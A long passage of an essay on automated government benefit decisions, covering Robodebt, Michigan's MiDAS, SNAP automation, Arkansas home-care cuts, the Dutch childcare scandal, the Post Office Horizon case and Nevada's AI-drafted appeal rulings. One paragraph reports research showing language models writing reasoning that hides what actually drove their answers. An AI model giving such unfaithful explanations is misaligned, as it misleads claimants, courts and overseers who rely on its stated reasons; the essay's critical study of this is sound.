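All of these measures take time, and there is good evidence that the amount of time reviewers have affects what they approve. American patent examiners get less time per application with each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. These examiners are skilled officials reviewing documents that people wrote, so the effect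 doesn't depend on AI.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, which did the opposite of protecting their time for review. An agency could instead cap the number of documents each reviewer may approve in a day and have the software stop sending more once the reviewer reaches the cap. Managers could then see the backlog build up. Reviewing 800 documents a day at 12 minutes each takes 20 people. An agency that won't pay for them can still check a sample, as long as it stops claiming that someone reviews every document.

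## Automated welfare debts and the casework they replaced

A supervisor with 36 seconds per document can still refuse to sign one. In the 2010s, Australia and Michigan removed that step for many people on benefits. Australia's Department of Human Services sent debt notices, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued fraud findings, often without any official having checked that the debt or fraud existed. Both agencies used rule-based software, not language models, so the errors did not come from AI inventing facts.

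### From a question to a debt notice

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to the department, and each employer tells the Australian Taxation Office how much it paid them, often as one figure for the financial year. The department had compared the two sets of records for years. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, describes what officers did when the records disagreed. Each year they reviewed the most suspicious files, about 20,000 of them, and contacted the recipients. If that didn't explain the difference, they required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after these checks.

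The scheme that became known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ran until late 2019.

| | Earlier casework | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Files | About 20,000 a year, chosen as the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, with more years added later |
| What a mismatch meant | A reason to investigate | A debt, unless the recipient disproved it |
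| Who obtained the pay records | An officer with legal powers over employers | The recipient |
| Income in each fortnight | The actual amount, with averaging only in limited circumstances | The employer's total, spread evenly, unless the recipient supplied something better |

Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed about 43 years to review 866,857. Because their time was expensive, the department had reviewed only the cases most likely to show a real debt. The Royal Commission pointed out that those reviews had probably already recovered most of the money that recipients owed.

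Recipients could not easily do the officers' work, because they lacked the officers' power to compel employers to produce records, and some employers had gone out of business. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. Some of those who logged in confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it.

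### Thirteen fortnights of wages

Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits. Her employer reports that it paid her A$33,800 in the financial year, and the software divides this by 26:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{13 \times 2{,}600 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1{,}300$$

The software therefore attributes A$1,300 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose her benefit was A$530 a fortnight, roughly the rate for a single unemployed adult in 2016, and that people lost it entirely once they earned about A$1,000. By the software's calculation she was entitled to no benefit, so the department claims back 13 fortnights at A$530, or A$6,890. It also adds a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", bringing the total to A$7,579, although she owes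 nothing.

More generally, if $b(y)$ is the benefit due to someone who earns $y$ in a fortnight, the false debt for a person who reported honestly is

$$\sum_{i \in B} \left[\, b(y_i) - b(\bar{y}) \,\right]$$

where $B$ is the set of fortnights in which she received benefits, $y_i$ is what she earned in fortnight $i$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average. The sum is zero for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Averaging also understates the woman's income in the fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't cancel the error, because she received no benefit then. The method was therefore least accurate for people who moved in and out of work, and they are the people unemployment benefits are mainly for.

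Her debt also depends on the dates her employer entered. If the employer had entered only the 26 weeks she worked, the software would have spread her wages over 13 fortnights and calculated no debt. But employers were allowed to enter the whole financial year.

Someone who had hidden a steady job would produce a similar mismatch, so the department was right to look for mismatches. It could not use an annual total to tell the two cases apart, so its officers used to ask for the pay records.

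Adding staff would not have solved the problem. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which officers handled the cases but still raised debts from the tax data when people did not reply. They would presumably have sent the woman the same bill. The earlier procedure protected her because it required the officer to find out what she earned in each fortnight.

### The advice that Cabinet did not see

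The Department of Human Services ran the payments, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy behind them. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

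By early March, the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

As complaints mounted, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a forum in Bovens's sense, opened an investigation in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that officials withheld from the Ombudsman the instructions behind the lawyers' 2014 advice and falsely suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it ran for another two and a half years. It ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply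 with the law.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers six people the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. It concluded that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that both engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because courts could not admit key statements made during its investigation.

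The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken social security law, and she described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. Many of the remedies she recommended are themselves paperwork (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). She recommended that each new proposal to Cabinet state whether it needs legislation and include any legal advice on that question. She also recommended that officials who leave legal advice in draft record why, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with an agency under investigation.

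Requiring only a statement would not have stopped Robodebt, because the 2015 proposal did address legislation and got it wrong. Attaching the advice is more promising, since a minister could compare it with the statement. The Royal Commission also wanted agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine, and proposed a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules takes little effort, and anyone who saw the averaging rule could have worked out by hand how it would affect a seasonal worker. Services Australia, which has replaced the Department of Human Services, reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The government rejected another proposal, which would have removed the special freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents.

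### What the debts cost

When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation.

That settlement came before the Royal Commission's evidence, and the claimants' lawyers successfully appealed. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million in June 2026. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of about A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had expected.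 Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

Compensation counts as income unless the law exempts it, so the payouts could have reduced robodebt victims' benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a government plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, and Parliament passed the bill in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

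### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency was under severe financial pressure when it ordered the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The state's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3 percent, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS began issuing fraud findings in October 2013 and also searched claims going back six years.

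Claimants who sued in federal court described how MiDAS worked. It compared a person's claims with employers' wage records and, when they disagreed, sent an online questionnaire, sometimes to an account the person no longer checked. If nobody answered within about ten days, or the answers fitted certain patterns, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. The claimants also said that MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so a man who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when he claimed benefits.

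Australia's system told people they owed money, but Michigan's accused them of fraud, which is more serious. A person can owe money because of an honest mistake, but fraud requires intent, which a comparison of wage records cannot show. The state later acknowledged that no one had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had added large fines automatically (Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024)).

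Several published error rates for MiDAS measure different things. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, and reversed 85 percent of the accusations. The journalist Robert Charette broke down the same total in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 and reported that the 85 percent applies only to findings the computer made alone.

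| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 92% | Appeals in which fraud was not upheld, from a 2016 review by the state auditor |
| 93% | About 22,000 computer-made findings that the state reviewed first |
| 85% | All 40,195 findings that the computer made alone |
| 44% | 22,589 findings in which staff had some involvement |

The 92 percent figure, from Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), covers only people who appealed, so it has the same weakness as the 90 percent figure for UnitedHealth. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies the 93 percent to findings that no person had reviewed. The 85 percent figure is better for computer-made findings as a whole because it comes from the complete review. Together, the last two rows give about 44,100 wrong findings out of 62,784,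 or 70 percent.

The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, although those cases may also have been different from the start. A rate of 44 percent was still far too high for accusations of fraud. These figures don't show how many people owed nothing, because the state could reverse a fraud finding and still conclude that it had overpaid someone by mistake.

The auditor also found that the agency failed in 2014 to give the accused proper notice, so many of them could not appeal in time. In 2017 the agency began refunding $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* could claim money from the state (Michigan Public (2022)). That October the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, which a judge finally approved in January 2024.

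Only about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people whom MiDAS accused could share in the settlement, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It covered people whose wages or other property the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit began, because Michigan law set a six-month limit on such claims. Many of those excluded had lost money in the system's first year and a half.

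### Decisions reserved for public employees

The American food-stamp programme, SNAP, has a rule meant to keep a person involved in benefit decisions. States run the programme, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it. According to USDA guidance, the Food and Nutrition Act allows only employees hired under a merit system to interview applicants, decide eligibility and benefit amounts, or make changes that may affect either. A merit system fills public jobs by open competition and protects employees from dismissal for political reasons. Contractors may answer questions, screen applications and collect documents.

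The rule gives an applicant a caseworker who can say no to a manager. Civil-service protection gives that caseworker less to fear than UnitedHealth's staff, who, according to the complaint against the company, could lose their jobs for departing from a computer's prediction. USDA also warned states in 2009 that outsourcing had made enrolment more complicated.

But having public employees do the work does not always protect people. Civil servants designed Robodebt and hid its legal problems, and in its 2015 manual version, officers applied a rule that was wrong. Federal rules also require merit staff in unemployment insurance, yet Michigan let MiDAS issue findings on its own. The food-stamp rule protects people when the employee has enough time and evidence to disagree with the software, but it requires neither.

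The rule may now loosen. In March 2025 the federal personnel office gave states more freedom over staffing. NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, told its counties that the change could let retired caseworkers, or staff hired on merit in another county, return through a contract agency and do the full range of eligibility work. This could help short-staffed offices, though agency workers would presumably lose some of the protection that justifies the rule. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), USDA says it is still working out how the personnel office's guidance fits with the Act, but it invites states to propose trials in which non-merit staff certify applications.

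If such trials succeed, a state could hire one company to supply both the software and the people who approve its output. Medicare's WISeR trial already works that way, and the separation of duties in SNAP would be just as weak.

### What bots may do alone

USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) distinguishes between bots and AI. A bot is a program that carries out set tasks by fixed rules, such as copying an address from one database to another. The memo defines AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. States may use the kinds of bot on USDA's list after notifying the department, but they need its approval to use AI.

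Most of the approved bots stop when a case needs judgement. Illinois has one that processes a household's periodic report if nothing has changed, and otherwise creates a task for a caseworker. Georgia's bot fills in some renewal applications, flags conflicts with the file, and leaves a merit employee to certify them. New Mexico's BabyBot uses information from hospitals to add newborns to a family's case. Kentucky's telephone agent takes a recipient's answers, records a spoken signature, and processes the report if there are no changes.

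These bots save work for caseworkers and recipients, and a mistake usually leaves a person's benefits unchanged. Texas, however, uses a bot to make an adverse decision without a caseworker. The bot compares cases with official death records and, if it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, sends a notice that the state will take action on the benefits. It is probably right nearly every time, and a mistaken notice warns a living person to object before the payments stop. But like Robodebt and MiDAS, the system relies on the recipient to reply, and some people won't.

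USDA requires states that use AI to explain how they will limit bias and monitor accuracy, and how the tool will affect access to the programme and the work of merit staff. They must also describe how they will audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals. Such an audit would have been difficult with MiDAS, which issued fraud findings without anyone examining whether the person had intended to deceive.

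The tools on USDA's list are far simpler than an AI agent that could run a whole case. Vendors and officials are discussing such agents. The American Public Human Services Association's *Policy & Practice* (2026), a magazine for people who run these programmes, has an article on "agentic AI" alongside pieces by the association's commercial partners. Under the merit rule, an agent could prepare a case but not certify it.

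### The price of a payment error

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law Congress passed in July 2025, gives states a strong reason to buy new tools. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the new law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost, depending on the rate. The law also cuts the federal share of administrative costs, so states must become more accurate with less federal help to pay for staff.

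The national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake cites a Brookings analysis in which 35 states could have to contribute at that year's rates. The amount owed jumps at each threshold, so a state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would owe $50 million with an error rate of 6.1 percent and nothing with 5.9 percent. The law also delays the charge for up to two years in states with particularly high error rates. In *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities criticises this delay as unfair to more accurate states.

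Reviewers calculate SNAP's payment error rate by redoing a sample of cases. It is not a fraud rate, because it includes underpayments and most errors are unintentional. In *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rachidi (2026) argues that the debate has overlooked the low-income households that improper payments affect most. The criticism is fair, because a family that gets too little goes short of food, and one that gets too much may have to repay the excess.

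The main rate excludes wrongful refusals, which reviewers measure separately and which do not affect the new charge. Suppose a caseworker is unsure about an applicant with irregular wages. If she approves the application and gets the amount wrong, the error counts against the state, but if she wrongly refuses it, the state is charged nothing. A legislature that wanted to discourage both kinds of error could include wrongful refusals in the charge.

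### Flags before approval

States are responding to the penalties by buying AI to look for mistakes before benefits go out. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes these systems as untested. Michigan, which ran MiDAS, has a system called MiCARA that combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. Nevada paid about $1 million for a product from the software company SAS that gives each possible error a risk score, and West Virginia is installing the same product for nearly $900,000. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for machine learning, and seven members of Congress questioned the plan, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

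All these states except Florida have said that the systems assist caseworkers and don't replace them. This use of AI is closer to Australia's earlier casework than to Robodebt, because a mismatch prompts an official to look at the file. The check also comes before payment, so a correct flag can spare a family from repaying money it has already spent.

The published results are limited. MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors. That is less than nine dollars per review, and less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $250 million in food stamps Michigan issues each month. SAS reported that its product helped Nevada find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. If those overpayments were real, eight months of them would equal the purchase price, but the money is mostly federal and Nevada gains chiefly through a lower error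 rate. Nevada says the system has not led to mistaken denials or delays. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags cases that have no errors.

The number of wrong flags matters because a flag can lead to a refusal. A caseworker who sees one will often ask the applicant for another payslip or a letter from a landlord. If the applicant doesn't send it in time, the caseworker can refuse the application for missing documents. The state will record this as a refusal by a human official on ordinary grounds, and officials could truthfully say that AI made no decision, even though the applicant lost food assistance because of a software flag that nobody resolved.

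A state can test for this by having the software score every application but hiding the flags from caseworkers in a randomly chosen tenth of cases. If applicants in the other nine-tenths lose benefits more often, reviewers can check whether the people who lost them were eligible. The comparison would also show whether the flags reduce payment errors. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates warn there is little evidence of safeguards, and a trial like this would provide some of that evidence.

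### Work checks and wage records

The 2025 law also extended SNAP's work requirements to more people, including adults up to 64. Enrolment fell by more than 13 percent in 12 months, far more than the government had estimated, according to PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) argues that such a large drop suggests the losses extend to people the new limits did not target, including children, older people and people with disabilities. Enrolment totals can't show how many of those who left were still eligible, but Arkansas's Medicaid rule is a reason for concern because people there lost coverage mainly for not reporting their work.

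Software could prevent much of that by confirming work from records that states already hold. But employers usually report wages to the state by quarter, and the work rule applies by month. A man who works a total of 240 hours in January and February and none in March averages 80 hours a month, which is enough, so a state that relies on the average would wrongly approve him for March. A woman who works 160 hours in March and none in the previous two months averages 53 hours, and appears to have failed in all three months although she met the rule in March.

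The state can use the same records safely if it approves people who appear to have worked enough and asks the others for details. The man's case costs the state a month of food stamps. The woman can send her March payslips, or a caseworker can call her employer.

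## Case files, reasons and appeals

A woman whose wage records wrongly suggest that she worked too little can correct them with payslips, but only if somebody tells her that the wage records are the problem. To contest a decision against her, she needs notice while she can still act on it. She needs the actual reasons for the decision, or she will argue about the wrong thing, and she needs the file, because the mistake may be in a document she has never seen. Someone with the power to change the decision also has to consider what she sends. Michigan's agency failed to give proper notice to many of the people it accused, and Robodebt notified people of a debt but left them to disprove it.

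### What American courts require

The US Constitution forbids states to take property from people without due process of law, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court applied this to welfare. New York City had been able to stop a family's payments first and hold a full hearing later. The Court required the hearing to come first, because people with nothing else to live on can hardly prepare a case while they wait. The city had to give detailed reasons in advance and let recipients speak and question hostile witnesses. An impartial person had to decide using only the evidence and the rules, and state the reasons for the decision.

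*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirements more flexible. The Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those decisions rested mostly on medical reports. Courts now usually weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of losing it by mistake (and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk), and what that safeguard would cost the government.

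The justices discussed the risk of error in numbers. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that the agency itself later found that nearly 59 percent of the decisions people appealed to a hearing were wrong. The Court replied that it had to consider the error rate across all denials, which it put at about 12 percent. Even that figure, like the appeal figures for UnitedHealth, left out errors that no review had uncovered.

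Officials can't escape these duties by blaming the software. When people accused by MiDAS sued, state employees argued that the system, not they, had caused the harm. According to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2019 because the employees "implemented and oversaw MiDAS" and enforced its findings.

### Home-care hours that nurses could not explain

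Arkansas automated decisions about home care in a way that left out the reasons. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. The state then used software to make that decision. The nurse still asked the questions, but an algorithm used about 60 of the factors she recorded to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

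Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of care a week until the new system cut her to 32. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that nurses asked about such cuts could only say that the computer had made them. A nurse could see that a client's condition had not improved, but she couldn't tell which answer had lowered the hours and could no longer restore them.

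Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, led by Kevin De Liban, sued and forced the state to reveal how the calculation worked. They learned that the company that installed the software had left out diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. De Liban described an assessor who recorded no foot problems for a client because the client's foot had been amputated. A federal judge found the state's notices inadequate. In 2018 a state judge struck down the system because the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

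The state had a respectable reason for the change, since nurses had been assigning different hours of care to people with similar needs. The algorithm treated similar clients alike, but it also repeated the same mistakes for all of them. If the state had sent each client a letter showing her group and the answers that put her there, clients would probably have caught the diabetes error within weeks, because they know whether they have diabetes.

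### All of the money or none

Dutch parents lacked almost everything they needed to appeal. The state pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount after the year ends, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For more than a decade, the tax administration held that a parent who couldn't document her whole share had no right to any of the benefit. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000, and the mother could document only €1,700 of her €2,000 share. She would have owed €250 if the benefit had been reduced in proportion, but the tax administration would have demanded the full €10,000.

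The demands ruined many families. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, and this label shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

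Parents often didn't know which document the tax administration thought was missing, so they sent whatever they had. Some never got a complete file, and in some appeals the judges did not have one either. When parents got their files in late 2019, many found page after page blacked out. The state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, resigned that December.

From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that having a non-Dutch nationality raised the score, and that reviewers were not told why the model had picked a case, so they couldn't examine the grounds for suspicion. The Dutch data-protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. But the model did not set the size of the debts, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined some people if the model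 had chosen them at random. Officials also found other families by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency.

Appeals should have stopped the rule. Some district courts tried to soften it, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, kept ruling that the law left no room for proportionality. Its judges were formally independent but considered themselves bound by the same rule as the officials. The Council reversed its position in October 2019, although the wording of the law had not changed. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

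### A shortfall on the screen

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many branches, had to cover any shortfall. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often treated the figure as proof of theft or false accounting, and it prosecuted more than 700 people between 1999 and 2015.

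For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could alter that branch's accounts. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change and delete branch data remotely, and that in the older version of Horizon they could make it look as if the subpostmaster had done it. Horizon's records were therefore not a reliable audit trail. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

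A legal presumption made it harder for defendants to challenge Horizon. A 1984 law had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that most computer errors are obvious or come from the data people enter. Courts went back to presuming "that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary" (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

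The subpostmasters did not have that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that they were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, and Computer Weekly quotes the argument that they could only point to the shortfalls. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data before a jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing £74,000. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

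It is uncertain how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults probably mattered more. Under the 1984 rule, someone might have signed a statement that Horizon worked, and the trials might have gone the same way. But defence lawyers would have had a named person to question and a reason to demand the error logs.

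Reform has been slow. In early 2026 peers tried to change the law through a bill on victims and courts. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February amendment that would have restored the 1984 rule. Baroness Chakrabarti's milder version in March would have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required them to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that every phone network works. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, cited a letter from the minister on stricter rules in other countries. In Germany, for example, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output.

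Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to work through court rules instead. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer glitch could make a case without access to the system that produced the evidence (Hansard). Rules on paperwork can solve that problem only if they also require disclosure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* show that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. Members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked.

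Those draft rules are meant to make parties comply with existing law on hearsay and machine evidence, and that law expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was working properly. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, had proposed going further by varying scrutiny with the type of software and placing the burden of proof on the prosecution. That seems better, because the prosecution can usually get the logs and the defendant can't.

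### Explanations written after the decision

If Arkansas had sent Tammy Dobbs a well-written letter saying that her hours reflected her current mobility and the support available at home, it would have sounded more helpful than a nurse blaming the computer. But it would have hidden the error, because her hours were based on the group the algorithm had put her in, and nothing in the letter would have led her lawyer to that group.

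A reason drove a decision if changing it could have changed the result. An explanation written afterwards only has to make the result look sensible. It may be true, but the person who receives it can't tell. Rule-based software can print the real reasons, although agencies often don't set it up to. This is harder with a language model, because the reasons it writes are also generated text and may not describe how it reached its answer.

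In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave two models of that time sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. When this led to wrong answers, the models wrote reasoning that supported them without mentioning the pattern. Later models may explain their answers more faithfully, but an agency would have to test that on its own kind of case.

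People also give reasons that don't explain their decisions. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right, then praised its quality. An official can also write a letter that conceals why she refused a claim. But until recently a convincing false explanation took effort, and agencies that didn't know their reasons tended to send vague letters, which lawyers could treat as a warning sign. An AI tool can write a specific and courteous letter for every case, even when it has overlooked half the evidence.

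Generating reasons after a decision also makes court review less useful. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have generally upheld an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made it, which stops government lawyers from inventing better ones later. This rule is based on the assumption that someone relied on those grounds. If software wrote them after producing the result, the court may be reviewing an argument that nobody relied on.

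An agency can check the stated reasons for a decision by running the case again with one of them altered. If a ruling says that a man lost his benefits because he ignored two warnings from his employer, removing the warnings should at least weaken the case against him. If the refusal is just as firm and only the justification changes, the original reason had no real effect on the decision. Because language models don't always give the same answer twice, the agency would need to repeat the comparison several times.

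### Nevada's drafted rulings

Nevada is already using AI to write the reasons for rulings on unemployment appeals. When the state refuses someone unemployment benefits, they can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears both sides and issues a written ruling. The pandemic left a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, and the employment department asked Google for help.

The referee still holds the hearing, usually by video. Software transcribes it, and Google's model reads the transcript and the documents, looks up the law, and drafts a ruling. The referee then checks and signs the draft. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026) reports that two state workers take part in each case. Claimants don't have to consent.

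This preserves most of what *Goldberg* requires, including a hearing before a person. The referee also knows more than most reviewers of AI drafts, because she heard the witnesses. But in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both problems had been fixed. A referee would probably notice testimony missing from the draft, but she might not notice a missing attachment that she had only skimmed.

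The department's accounts of the project are not fully consistent. In May 2025 its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that work which once took hours "now takes five minutes", and spoke as if referees were already using the tool. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claims that decisions came up to 75 percent faster and that consistency had "significantly improved", but it gives no accuracy figure. Ten months after Stanfield spoke, the department was still testing the tool and planned to start using it within weeks. Sewell admitted that teaching it to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected.

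The time saved depends on the case. Stanfield allowed three to five minutes for checking a draft, while a spokesperson later said 10 to 30. A complicated ruling that used to take three hours might then take about half an hour, but a simple one that used to take ten minutes might take longer.

Google's contract requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine rulings in ten to be correct. At exactly that rate, 10,000 drafts would include 1,000 wrong ones, and referees who caught four in five would still sign 200. It is unclear whether that is worse than before, because the department has published no error rate for rulings that referees wrote alone. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between wrongly refusing a claimant and wrongly paying one. And if referees used to reject, say, 70 percent of appeals, a program that rejected every appeal would match their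 decisions 70 percent of the time.

In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the consultant Bryan Driscoll applies the *Mathews* factors to the tool. He argues that people who have lost their jobs have a great deal at stake, and that referees will drift towards approving what the software drafts because the process is designed for speed. His first point is strong, and the second is a prediction that automation bias makes reasonable. The department could test that prediction by having referees record a provisional ruling at the end of each hearing and counting how often they changed it after seeing the draft.

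So far nobody has done such a review. The department was using the tool by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said nobody had examined cases in which the system failed or staff deferred to it. Her colleague Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who couldn't reach a human during an appeal, although it is unclear whether this tool was responsible. A legislative committee has asked for a bill on transparency and bias in government AI, which lawmakers will consider in the session that opens in February 2027. Neal told the outlet she will ask for an audit if agencies say that everything is fine.

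### Evaluation as a legal duty

Ho and colleagues, a group led from Stanford, think the law already requires something close to what Neal wants. They start from the second *Mathews* factor, the risk that a procedure will wrongly take away someone's benefits. A court can't weigh that risk if nobody has measured the error rate. They argue that an agency that adopts AI without measuring it therefore probably violates due process, and that its decision to adopt the tool is probably also "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to strike down careless agency action.

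The older system had problems too. In 2023, states handled nearly half of food-stamp refusals improperly or without adequate notice. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times the normal level in some places, and one state that needed at least three times as many staff increased its staff by only 42 percent. Refusing to automate can cost people money they are owed, and so can automating badly. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had flagged as possible fraud, and more than half turned out to be legitimate.

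To show how little agencies know about their own tools, the group asked the same three questions of the chatbots that 25 states offered to people seeking unemployment benefits.

| Question | Helpful answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 |
| What documents do I need to file? | 8 |
| Am I eligible if I quit my job because of health issues? | 6 |

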